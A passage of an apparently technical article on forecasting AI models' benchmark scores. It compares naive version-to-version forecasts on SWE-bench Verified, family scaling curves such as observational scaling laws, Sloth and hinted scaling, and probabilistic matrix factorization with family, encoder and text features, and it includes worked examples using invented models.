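| GPT 5.1 | 69.8 | 69.0 | – |
| GPT 5.2 | 75.8 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 78.2 | 75.8 | 79.2 |
| GPT 5.5 | 82.6 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

For GPT 5.5, the earlier steps were 0.8, 6.0 and 2.4 points. Adding their mean, 3.1, to the previous version's score gives a forecast of 81.3, which is 1.3 points too low. GPT 5.6 Sol gained 13.6 points, so the no-change and average-step forecasts were both far too low. Over the four releases for which both forecasts exist, the mean absolute error is 6.6 points for the no-change forecast and 4.4 points for the average-step forecast.

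Seven product lines have at least four releases in Vals AI's table. The same calculation for each gives:

| Product line | Releases | First and last scores | MAE, no change | MAE, average past step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 6 | 69.0, 96.2 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 76.4, 97.0 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| GLM | 5 | 69.4, 95.4 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Kimi | 5 | 60.2, 93.4 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Grok | 5 | 57.8, 95.6 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
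| Gemini Flash | 5 | 75.0, 80.0 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| MiniMax | 4 | 74.8, 75.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| All 21 forecasts | | | 5.8 | 4.5 |

The average step was closer in 16 of the 21 cases. It did worse where progress was slow, as in the Gemini Flash line, where one early gain of 3.8 points made all the later forecasts too high. It can also be far off when there is only one past step to average. Grok 4.20 scored 14.4 points more than Grok 4, so the forecast for Grok 4.3 was 86.6, but the model scored 71.4.

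Across the seven lines, the 28 changes from one release to the next ranged from −0.8 to 15.2 points, with a median of about 4. The large gains were disproportionately recent. The latest release brought the biggest gain so far in the GPT, Claude Opus, GLM and Kimi lines, so an average of past changes was too low for all four. The pace of progress may have changed, which an average of earlier changes would not capture.

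The average step also becomes unreliable near the top of the scale. Adding the Claude Opus line's average step to Opus 5's 97.0 gives 102. Failure counts are more informative at this level. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, unsolved tasks fell from 118 to 109, 90, 57 and then 15. A forecaster could predict the proportion of remaining failures that the next model will eliminate, which never produces a score above 100. Even so, the last few points may be a poor measure of ability, since Epoch AI has estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks have errors.

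In these runs, Vals AI used each provider's default settings apart from the token limit, and the amount of reasoning varied. For example, the GPT 5.4 result is for its "xhigh" effort setting, while Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking)* lists that model's effort as "max". Some of the steps will therefore include a change in effort as well as model.

### Releases that scored below their predecessor

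In four of the 28 steps, the newer model scored slightly lower than its predecessor. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.3, MiniMax-M2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 each solved between two and four fewer tasks out of 500. A score near 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so these models were probably about as good as their predecessors. Gemini 3.8 Flash used about two thirds more tokens per task than Gemini 3.7 Flash, so its users paid more for roughly the same result.

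Small gains deserve the same caution. Vals AI has Opus 4.6 ahead of Opus 4.5 by 1.8 points. But in a February 2026 run by the SWE-bench team, reported by Willison, Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, ahead of Opus 4.6.

Two larger drops occurred outside the seven lines. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 41.4, 4 points below Grok 4 Fast, possibly because it used only about a third as many tokens per task. Qwen 3.7 Max scored 68.8, 4 points below the preview version of Qwen 3.6 Max, with no such difference in tokens. Qwen 3.8 Max then scored 85.6. A forecaster who expected another 4-point drop would have predicted 64.8 and missed by almost 21 points, while one who expected no change would have missed by about 17.

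When two versions of a model are tested in different harnesses, the newer one can appear to have regressed when it hasn't. GPT 5.5 scored 82.6 in mini-SWE-agent but 76.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Comparing the Codex score with GPT 5.4's 78.2 in mini-SWE-agent would make the newer model look worse.

Some regressions are large and affect only one ability. Opus 4.7 scored 3.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, but on MRCR v2, a test of finding details in very long texts, the score fell from 91.9% to 59.2%. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes the drop to Opus 4.6's very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 does not support. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 took first place on Artificial Analysis' overall index while its hallucination rate, roughly how often it guesses when it does not know, rose by 14 points to 50%. A forecast based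 on the general trend would have wrongly predicted improvement in both cases.

Scientists who track models over time now look for releases that score lower than the previous one in their family. The leaderboard for *MaCBench*, LamaLab and M3RG's test of whether vision-language models can help with scientific work, marks each of these releases with a red triangle.

### What version numbers convey

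Within a product line, a model with a higher version number usually scores higher, as happened in 24 of the 28 steps above. The size of the increase in version number is a much weaker guide to the size of the gain. GLM gained 2.0 points from 4.7 to 5, its smallest gain, and 12.6 points from 5.2 to 5.3, its largest. MiniMax gained 1.2 points from M2.7 to M3. Developers choose these numbers, and no common rule ties them to new weights, a larger model or any amount of improvement.

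A higher version number does not even mean a higher score when the models come from different product lines. Anthropic sells Claude Opus and Claude Fable as separate lines, and the results table in its *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) includes both. One of the tests is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI models real freelance projects. In an example from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

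| Model | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |

Opus 5.5 has a higher version number than Fable 5.2 but scored about half as much. GPT-6 Astra has the highest version number of the four models but ranks third by score. Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort, while the other models ran at their highest available setting, so extra effort is unlikely to explain Fable's lead.

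The gain from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 also varied widely by benchmark. Anthropic gives percentage scores for both versions on 11 tests. The gain was 4.6 points on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, and 37.3 on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics simulation. Copying Fable 5.1's scores would have produced a mean absolute error of 17.6 points, three times the error of the no-change forecasts on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the difference is probably that developers choose which tests to put in a launch table, and new models look best on tests with plenty of room for improvement. A forecaster should therefore base the expected gain on each benchmark on past gains on that same benchmark.

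A developer's own comparison can be a better guide than the version number. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports that the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Forecasts copied from Fable 5.1's scores on the same 11 tests would have been off by 7.3 points on average, and ten of the 11 would have been too low. The error would have been 3.4 points on the Remote Labor Index and nearly 20 on Chartography, a test of reading charts.

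## Predicting a new size from a family's scaling curve

Developers often release a family in several sizes. A forecaster who has scores for the small members can fit a curve through them and extend it to a larger one. Researchers call such a curve a *scaling law*. Its horizontal axis is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training took, which they estimate as

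C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

Most open families have only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve on every benchmark. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pool data from many families.

### Observational scaling laws

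Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most between models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single sum captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three sums together captured about 97%. The main sum works as a general capability score:

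S = Σ γᵢBᵢ,

where Bᵢ is the model's score on benchmark i and γᵢ is that benchmark's weight. The largest weights were 0.55 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.45 for the knowledge test MMLU.

Within a family, the capability score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S ≈ θ × log₁₀(C/10²¹) + ν.

The slope θ is the capability that the family gains from ten times more compute, and the intercept ν is its capability at 10²¹ FLOPs. Each family has its own slope and intercept. A sigmoid then turns capability into accuracy on the benchmark of interest:

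accuracy ≈ σ(βS + α).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that Tamura and colleagues use in their lineage method. The parameters β and α depend only on the benchmark, so models from every family can be used to estimate them.

These are the lines that Ruan and colleagues fitted for five families, with the capability that each line gives at 10²³ FLOPs:

| Family | Slope | Intercept | Capability at 10²³ FLOPs |
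|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| Falcon | 0.29 | −0.44 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | −0.92 | 0.12 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | −0.47 | −0.13 |
| OPT | 0.13 | −0.41 | −0.15 |

In all 12 plotted families, the line explained at least 94% of the variation in capability. That is weak evidence of a linear trend in a family like Llama 2, which has only three sizes, because a line usually fits three rising points well.

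### A worked example

Suppose a model family called Cedar has members with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. The two smaller models have scores on a maths test, and a forecaster wants to predict the largest model's score. Results from other families give β = 4 and α = −0.5 for this test.

| Model | log₁₀(C/10²¹) | Capability | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar 1B | 1.08 | −0.40 | 11% |
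| Cedar 10B | 2.08 | 0.05 | 43% |
| Cedar 100B (forecast) | 3.08 | 0.50 | 82% |

Capability rose by 0.45 when compute increased tenfold, so the slope is 0.45. The intercept is 0.05 − 0.45 × 2.08 ≈ −0.89. The largest model's predicted capability is therefore 0.45 × 3.08 − 0.89 ≈ 0.50, which the sigmoid converts to a predicted score of σ(4 × 0.50 − 0.5) = σ(1.5), or about 82%.

A straight line through the two accuracies would have predicted 75% for this model and an impossible 107% for one ten times larger. The sigmoid predicts 96% for the larger model.

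When only two models are known, small errors in their capability scores grow as the line is extended to larger sizes. If the score of Cedar 10B is 0.05 too low, the forecast for Cedar 100B is 0.10 too low, and the predicted accuracy should have been 87%. Extending the line by another factor of ten would increase the error to 0.15.

### Sloth: one slope for every family

A forecaster needs at least two scored members to draw a line. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced this to one by assuming that all families have the same slopes and differ only in their intercepts. They also replaced the single capability score with a few skills, and separated model size from the amount of training data. A model's level of skill k is

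θₖ = αₖ + β₁ₖ log N + β₂ₖ log D + β₃ₖ (log N × log D).

Each family has its own αₖ, which the team describes as its efficiency at turning compute into skill. In practice, this term covers everything that affects skill other than size and token count, such as data quality. All families share the same three β values for each skill. The third lets the benefit of a larger model depend on how much data it was trained on.

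Each benchmark then draws on the skills in its own proportions:

accuracy = γ + (1 − γ) × σ(Σ λₖθₖ + b),

where γ is the score from pure guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. With three skills, the benchmarks fell into groups that the team labelled reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. For 12 benchmarks and 30 families, this version of Sloth has 159 numbers to fit. A model with a separate intercept for every family and benchmark has 396.

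The risk is that a shared slope may not fit the family being forecast. Suppose the forecaster has scores only for Cedar 10B and borrows a slope from a family in the earlier table. Llama 2's slope of 0.52 would predict 86% accuracy for Cedar 100B, close to the 82% from Cedar's own line, but OPT's slope of 0.13 would predict 55%. An average over many families is safer than either, but it will be wrong for a family that gains unusually much or little from scale.

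### How accurate Sloth has been

In *Skilling laws*, a workshop abstract, Maia Polo and colleagues report that Sloth predicted the scores of larger models, such as Llama 3 70B, to within 3.5 points on average across the benchmarks in both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) later compared Sloth with simpler methods and with their own new version of it. The test models included Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the mean absolute error over 12 benchmarks.

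| Method | MAE (points) |
|---|---|
| Compute only, one curve for all families | 14.2 |
| Size and training tokens, one curve for all families | 11.0 |
| Compute, with a family intercept | 4.8 |
| Sloth, two skills | 11.7 |
| Sloth, three skills | 5.9 |
| Sloth, four skills | 8.3 |
| Cai and colleagues' method, four skills | 7.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the family intercept. Adding it to the simplest curve cut the error by two thirds, and the more elaborate skill models did no better. The gain was largest on MuSR, the test of reasoning over long stories, where the error fell from 25.6 to 4.3 points. The intercept made no difference on hard maths problems. Sloth's result depended heavily on the number of skills, which a forecaster has to choose before seeing the new model's scores.

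Cai and colleagues write that they removed the test models' families from the training data, but a method cannot estimate a family's intercept without any member of that family. They presumably kept the smaller siblings, as they did in a related experiment.

That experiment produced 95% prediction intervals instead of single numbers, and nearly all the intervals contained the true score. The intervals were wide for MuSR and for GPQA, the graduate science test, because scores on these two do not rise steadily with model size. Most of the width came from scatter in the scores and little from uncertainty about the curve, so adding more families would barely narrow the intervals.

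Both teams put a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different families, because tuning changes some skills much more than others. To predict a large chat model's score, a forecaster should therefore start from a small chat model.

### How many members of a new family are enough?

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, studied this question with 485 models from more than 40 families. They predicted *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, and not benchmark scores. Their formula was

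loss = e^E + e^A/N^α + e^B/D^β,

where E sets the family's general level, A and α describe the effect of size, and B and β describe the effect of data. All five numbers differed a lot between families. Even so, the team could often take A and α from earlier research and fit only the rest to the new family.

Sometimes a single model of the new family was then enough. For OLMo, a family of open models, a 1-billion-parameter member predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter member to within 1%. But predictions for OPT's largest model, with 175 billion parameters, were off by 37% when the largest known member had 8.7 billion parameters, and by 15% when it had 30 billion. T5-Pile, whose architecture differs from the rest, did not fit the borrowed numbers at all.

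If no numbers are borrowed, Choshen and colleagues consider five models "a safe bet", and these can be small. Several small models were sometimes more useful than one large one, because any single training run can be unusually good or bad. The loss can vary by up to 3.5% between runs that differ only in their random starting point, and the team regards an error of about 4% as the best a forecaster can usually expect.

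These results came from more favourable conditions than an outsider usually has. The team had many points on the curve because it used checkpoints saved while the single OLMo model was training. Most developers release only the finished model, which gives an outsider one point.

More recent evidence also shows that slopes differ between families. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measured the errors of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Over a tenfold increase in size, errors would fall by about 60% in Qwen3.5 and 21% in Ministral-3. Benchmark scores may behave differently, but these results are a reason not to assume that all families share one slope. Cai and colleagues list family-specific slopes as a direction for future work.

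### Do benchmark scores follow the curves?

Predictions are most accurate in controlled experiments, where one team trains all the models with the same recipe. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves directly from compute to accuracy and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was below 3 points, although the fit left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted that a larger held-out model would have a combined score of 0.3837 on a set of tasks, and the model scored 0.3865.

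A forecast's accuracy also depends on how much more compute the target model used than the known models. According to *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), using compute to forecast scores on one benchmark was useful as long as the known models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted curves became unreliable.

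*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved up and down, showed no trend or got worse. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one team's results but followed a clean curve in another's, which used a different number of answer options.

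The 39% may be too low for the methods described here. Lourie and colleagues looked for a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and they counted a sudden S-shaped rise as a failure. An observational scaling law allows for that shape. But an S-shaped curve is hard to extend when all the known models are on the flat part at the bottom, and small models often score near zero on hard benchmarks.

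Predictions from a family's smallest models can be badly wrong. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the scores of the largest model in several released families, including Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, from those of the smallest. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, an ordinary sigmoid fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%. Nearly any steep curve will fit when the known scores are almost zero.

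Their solution was to make the test easier for the small models by showing them part of a worked solution. They varied the share revealed, H, from none to all of it, and fitted one curve to all the results:

accuracy ≈ σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃),

with extra terms for the lowest and highest possible scores. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. Hints lift small models off the floor, so even a model that solves almost nothing alone supplies information about the slope. For Qwen2.5, the same two models now gave a forecast that was off by 3 points. Across all the families and benchmarks in the study, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

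The 21 points may not be typical of scaling curves, because van Adrichem and colleagues chose cases in which at least some models scored zero. Such cases are common on new, difficult benchmarks, though. The method works in a strict cold start, because the forecaster runs only the new model's smaller siblings. But it needs siblings that outsiders can run and written solutions to the questions.

While a model is still training, its developers can also predict its later accuracy from its accuracy record so far, which outsiders seldom have. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a neural network to do this. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for ordinary S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

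### The first member of a new family

A family with no scored members provides no data for estimating its intercept, and compute alone leaves a very wide range of possible scores. In the earlier table, 10²³ FLOPs correspond to a capability of −0.15 on OPT's line and 0.40 on Qwen's, or accuracies of 25% and 75% on the invented maths test.

Maia Polo and colleagues say their method's main limitation in prediction is that it needs at least one known member of the family. They also tried Sloth with a single intercept for all families. On some benchmarks this version was about as accurate as the full one, so a forecaster can use it there for a family's first member. On average, though, the error of 11 to 14 points in Cai and colleagues' comparison is a better guide to accuracy without a family term.

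An alternative is to predict a ceiling, meaning the score that only the best models with a given amount of compute exceed. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted ceilings to older models and checked them against later releases. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of what they expected. On maths, the ceiling kept rising over time, so one based on old models would be too low. Even with an accurate ceiling, the forecaster would still have to estimate how far below it a new family will start.

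### When compute or data size is secret

Developers of open models usually publish a model's parameter count but not always the number of training tokens. Forecasters can then use parameters in place of compute, as van Adrichem and colleagues did for the released families. This is reliable only if the developer trained all the sizes on similar amounts of data. If Cedar 100B had been trained on 8 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, its capability would be 0.77 and its maths accuracy 93%, 11 points above the forecast. For a mixture-of-experts model, the forecaster must also decide which parameter count to use.

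How much error a missing token count causes depends on the skill being tested. In Cai and colleagues' fit, mathematical skill rose faster with training data than with model size, while common-sense reasoning depended mainly on size. But Maia Polo and colleagues, using an overlapping set of models, found that reasoning, which in their analysis includes maths, depended mainly on size. Because these findings conflict, it is hard to say which benchmark predictions lose the most accuracy when the token count is missing.

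Developers of closed models usually publish neither number, so the forecaster cannot place the new model on the horizontal axis. A name such as "mini" or "Flash" shows that a model is smaller than its sibling but not by how much. The other half of Ruan and colleagues' method still works, because it computes the capability score from benchmark results without using compute. They fitted the curve using only models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from its scores on simpler tests. This approach requires several published scores for the new model, so it cannot be used in a strict cold start.

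## Filling in the score matrix with family and encoder features

Unlike a scaling curve, probabilistic matrix factorization (PMF) does not need the new model's size or its siblings' scores. It learns from the whole score matrix, including models from unrelated families, and its basic form uses only the scores. Salakhutdinov and Mnih introduced it in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (2007) to predict film ratings. They tested it on 100 million ratings that about 480,000 Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films. A forecaster can apply it to AI models by treating each model as a customer and each benchmark as a film.

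### Hidden vectors

PMF's hidden vectors, u for a model and v for a benchmark, are lists of numbers of the same length. The predicted score is their product:

r̂ = u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_D v_D.

A model's numbers can be thought of as its abilities, and a benchmark's numbers as how much each ability counts toward its score. The program looks for the numbers that best reproduce the known scores, so nobody chooses or labels the abilities. Zhao and colleagues found that about ten numbers per model were enough for their matrix. Using more reduced the error on the known scores to zero but did little to improve predictions of hidden ones.

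Here is how it might work with two numbers, using the invented Alder and Birch models from the first section. To put the benchmarks on a common scale, subtract each benchmark's average and divide by 10, so that a score of 60 on Charts becomes (60 − 52)/10 = 0.8. Suppose the program has found these vectors:

| Benchmark | Average score | Vector v |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 52 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Maths | 38 | (0.2, 1.2) |
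| Photos | 72 | (1.0, 0.1) |

If Alder 2's vector is (0.6, 0.4), its predicted result on Charts is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.72, or 59 points. The same calculation gives 44 on Maths and 78 on Photos. Alder 2's real scores were 60, 44 and 79.

Birch 1 scored 45 on Charts and 67 on Photos but was never tested on Maths. The vector (−0.44, −0.58) reproduces both known scores and predicts 30 on Maths, which is far more plausible than the 50 given by the mean of means.

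With so few scores, many different vectors would fit about equally well, so PMF needs some way to choose between them. It assumes in advance that every number in every vector comes from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. This assumption is the *prior*. Zhao and colleagues give the curve a standard deviation of 1. PMF also assumes that each real score equals the product u · v plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The most probable vectors are then those that minimise

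½ Σ (r − u · v)² + (σ²/2) × (Σ‖u‖² + Σ‖v‖²),

where the first sum runs over the known scores only, and the other two run over all models and all benchmarks. The first part penalises bad fits and the second penalises long vectors.

Zhao and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling to draw many sets of vectors instead of using only the most probable set. The sampling program moves step by step through possible sets and spends more time on the more probable ones. After 500 tuning steps, they keep 100 sets. Each set gives a slightly different prediction for a missing score. The average of these predictions is the forecast, and their standard deviation shows how uncertain it is.

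These uncertainties correlated with the actual errors, so they are useful for deciding what to test next. In a matrix that started with 20% of its scores visible, testing the most uncertain model-dataset pairs first reduced the remaining errors faster than testing pairs at random.

### What PMF predicts for a model with no scores

If a new model has no scores, its vector u does not appear in the first part of the formula. The only term that includes u is (σ²/2)‖u‖², which is smallest when every number in u is zero. The product of a zero vector with any other vector is zero, which is the average score on each rescaled benchmark. PMF would therefore predict the benchmark averages of 52, 38 and 72 for Alder 3, and for any other model with no scores, however capable it is.

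Sampling doesn't change this. For an unscored model, the sampled values of u are drawn from the prior and are independent of v, so the products average to zero. Their variance is the average of v₁² + v₂² + … over the samples. In the example, that gives a standard deviation of about 10 points for Charts and Photos and 12 for Maths, again for every new model. PMF therefore can't be used to rank two unscored models or to tell which is harder to predict.

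A single published score changes the picture considerably. If the benchmark vectors are already well known, one rescaled score r on a benchmark with vector v gives

u = r × v / (‖v‖² + σ²).

Suppose Alder's developer announces a score of 66 on Charts. Then r is 1.4. With noise of 5 points (σ = 0.5), Alder 3's vector becomes 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6)/1.25 ≈ (0.90, 0.67). The Maths forecast rises from 38 to 48 and the Photos forecast from 72 to 82. The actual scores were 58 and 80, so using the Charts score cuts the error from 20 points to 10 on Maths and from 8 points to 2 on Photos.

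The σ² in the denominator keeps the forecast closer to the average than it would be if based on the known score alone. This caution is sensible, but it means PMF adds little when there are very few scores. On the Netflix data, Salakhutdinov and Mnih found that for customers with fewer than five ratings, PMF was virtually no better than predicting each film's average rating.

One known score can also distort predictions if the benchmark is new. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) reports such a case from a test of its method, MatrixFormer, on tables of benchmark scores. Only two earlier models had scores on one of the benchmarks. Those scores were similar, so their standard deviation was tiny, and a new model scored 15 standard deviations above their average. For the group of models that included this one, kernel ridge regression,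 a standard statistical method, had about twice MatrixFormer's error. PMF users who rescale each benchmark by its known scores face the same risk.

### Constrained PMF

For customers with few ratings, Salakhutdinov and Mnih proposed *constrained PMF*, which starts a customer's vector at a point based on which films the customer has rated, whatever the ratings were, instead of at zero. Someone who has rated ten horror films probably likes horror. In one experiment, they kept the lists of rated films for 50,000 customers but discarded the ratings. The method's RMSE was 1.051 stars, compared with 1.073 for predicting each film's average rating.

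A similar method might work for AI models, since a developer's choice of which benchmarks to report is a clue to what the model is good at. But it would not help in a strict cold start, when a model has no reported scores. For a customer with no rated films, Salakhutdinov and Mnih set the adjustment to zero, so the forecast falls back to the averages.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the list of rated films with a description of the model. Each model m has a row of features, h, which records its family, its vision encoder and the number of parameters in its language backbone. Family and encoder are *one-hot* features, meaning that there is a separate column for each possible family or encoder, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 elsewhere. A matrix Y holds one hidden vector for each feature, and the model's full vector is

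u′ = u + hY.

The program learns Y from all the models in the matrix, at the same time as everything else. In a strict cold start u is still zero, but hY is not, so the new model inherits a forecast from its features. Suppose training has produced these rows of Y:

| Feature | Row of Y |
|---|---|
| Family: Alder | (0.1, 0.5) |
| Family: Birch | (−0.2, −0.3) |
| Encoder: CLIP | (−0.1, 0.0) |
| Encoder: SigLIP | (0.4, 0.1) |
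| Backbone size (above or below average) | (0.1, 0.3) |

Alder 3 uses SigLIP and has an average-sized backbone, so its feature row is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying this row by Y adds the Alder and SigLIP rows of Y, which gives (0.5, 0.6). The forecast on Charts is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76, or 60 points. The table shows the forecasts for Alder 3 and two other unscored models with the same encoder and an average-sized backbone.

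| New model | Hidden vector | Charts | Maths | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, plain PMF | (0, 0) | 52 | 38 | 72 |
| Alder 3 | (0.5, 0.6) | 60 | 46 | 78 |
| Birch 2 | (0.2, −0.2) | 52 | 36 | 74 |
| First model of a new family | (0.4, 0.1) | 56 | 40 | 76 |

For Alder 3, constrained PMF reduces the mean absolute error from 14 points with plain PMF to about 7. Copying Alder 2's scores does just as well, with an error of 7. Unlike copying, though, constrained PMF can combine evidence from several related models, including other developers' models that use the same encoder.

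The last row covers a family with no earlier members. The family's row of Y stays at zero because there are no scores to learn it from, so only the encoder contributes. If the encoder is also new, only the backbone's size is left to predict from.

### How much the features helped

Zhao and colleagues tested the features by hiding a random part of their matrix. They also tried a *learned prior*, in which the program estimates the average and spread of the models' vectors from the data instead of assuming 0 and 1. It uses no family or encoder information, and in a strict cold start it still gives every new model the same forecast. The table gives the RMSE on accuracy scores, in points, for a version of PMF that predicts several measures at once.

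| Scores hidden | Mean of means | No additions | Features | Learned prior | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.9 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 80% | 15.5 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| 90% | 16.6 | 16.1 | 14.5 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| 95% | 20.2 | 22.3 | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |

When most scores were visible, the features made the forecasts slightly worse, presumably because each model's own scores already contained the information its family and encoder could add. With 95% of scores hidden, the features cut the error by 3.5 points and took the method from worse than the mean of means to better. But the learned prior did almost exactly as well without them, and adding the features to it reduced the error by only another 0.3 to 0.8 points at the three sparser levels. Most of the improvement therefore came from handling scarce data more sensibly, and little of it from knowing the models' families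 and encoders.

These figures come from using both model and dataset features. When the team separated the two, the model features gave clear gains, while the dataset features helped very little.

The team also tried *oracle* features. They grouped the models by their complete results, including the hidden scores, and used each model's group as its feature. This can't be done in practice, because the hidden scores are the ones to be predicted, but it worked better than the hand-made features. Evidently, some groups of models perform alike, and family, encoder and size only partly identify these groups.

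A harder test used seven models that were not in the original matrix, five from Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL lines and two from DeepSeek. The program received all the older models' results and either 20% or 50% of the new models'.

| Method | RMSE, 20% known | RMSE, 50% known |
|---|---|---|
| Global mean | 0.390 | 0.389 |
| Mean of means | 0.303 | 0.311 |
| PMF | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| PMF with features and learned prior | 0.297 | 0.228 |

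These errors combine accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a measure of free-text answers on a different scale, so 0.297 does not mean 29.7 accuracy points. They are still useful for comparing methods. With 20% of the new models' scores known, plain PMF had a higher error than the mean of means, and the improved version had an error only 2% lower. With half the scores known, the improved version's error was 27% lower than that of the mean of means. The improved version has the learned prior as well as the features, so these gains cannot all be attributed to the features.

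Scores were easier to predict for new datasets than for new models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that new models often have novel designs and perform much better than older ones, which makes their scores hard to predict from those of older models.

The test also made it unusually hard for the family feature to improve predictions. The team put all seven new models in the Qwen family, but the only Qwen model among the 108 older ones was Qwen-VL-Chat. The program's only data on the family before the test therefore came from a model two generations behind some of those it had to predict. The feature would have a better chance of helping with a family that had several recent members.

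### Replacing hand-made features with text

With hand-made features, someone has to decide which facts matter and record them for every model. STAR, a system by Wang and colleagues, instead searches the web, research papers and Hugging Face for text describing each model's design, base model, improvements over earlier versions and reception by users. It collects only documents from within about eight days of the model's release and removes any benchmark scores, so that the text doesn't reveal the scores being predicted.

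A text encoder called BGE-M3 turns the collected text into a vector of 1,024 numbers, g, such that similar texts get similar vectors. A learned matrix X converts this into the ten numbers that PMF uses:

u′ = u + gX.

This is the same equation as before with g in place of the feature row h. STAR treats benchmarks the same way, using a vector made from their descriptions. A language model then adjusts the resulting forecasts, as a later section explains.

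Text is more useful than a one-hot column when a family is new. The column contains no information about the new family, but a new developer's model card will still resemble the cards of some older models, and the forecast can draw on those. Using text also adds many more unknowns. X has 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 entries for the models alone, and in the sparsest test the program had only 4,544 known scores to learn from. The Gaussian prior keeps most of the entries close to zero, but it can't guarantee that the program will learn the right similarities. The text may also leak information about scores even with the numbers removed, for example if a model card describes its model as the best open chart reader.

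In Wang and colleagues' sparsest test, where the newer models had an average of 1.4 known scores each, adding the text features reduced the RMSE from 12.82 to 9.95 points and the MAE from 8.18 to 6.47. The benefit was smaller when more scores were known, with the MAE falling from 5.0 to 4.3 at about 17 known scores per new model.

The paper also reports a test that adds the features one at a time under the same conditions. Its starting figure for plain PMF is different.

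| Method | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PMF, main comparison | 12.82 | 8.18 |
| Plain PMF, component test | 10.82 | 7.18 |
| With model features | 10.21 | 6.78 |
| With model and benchmark features | 9.95 | 6.47 |

Features improved RMSE by 2.87 points in the main comparison but by only 0.87 in the component test, with 0.61 of that coming from the model features. The two sets of figures for plain PMF differ by exact whole numbers (2.00 on RMSE, 1.00 on MAE, and 2.00, 2.00 and 4.00 on the three ranking measures). Two separate runs would be very unlikely to produce such differences, so at least one set probably contains a copying error. Until someone repeats the experiment, the smaller gain is the safer estimate. It is also closer to what Zhao and colleagues found when they added features to an already improved PMF.

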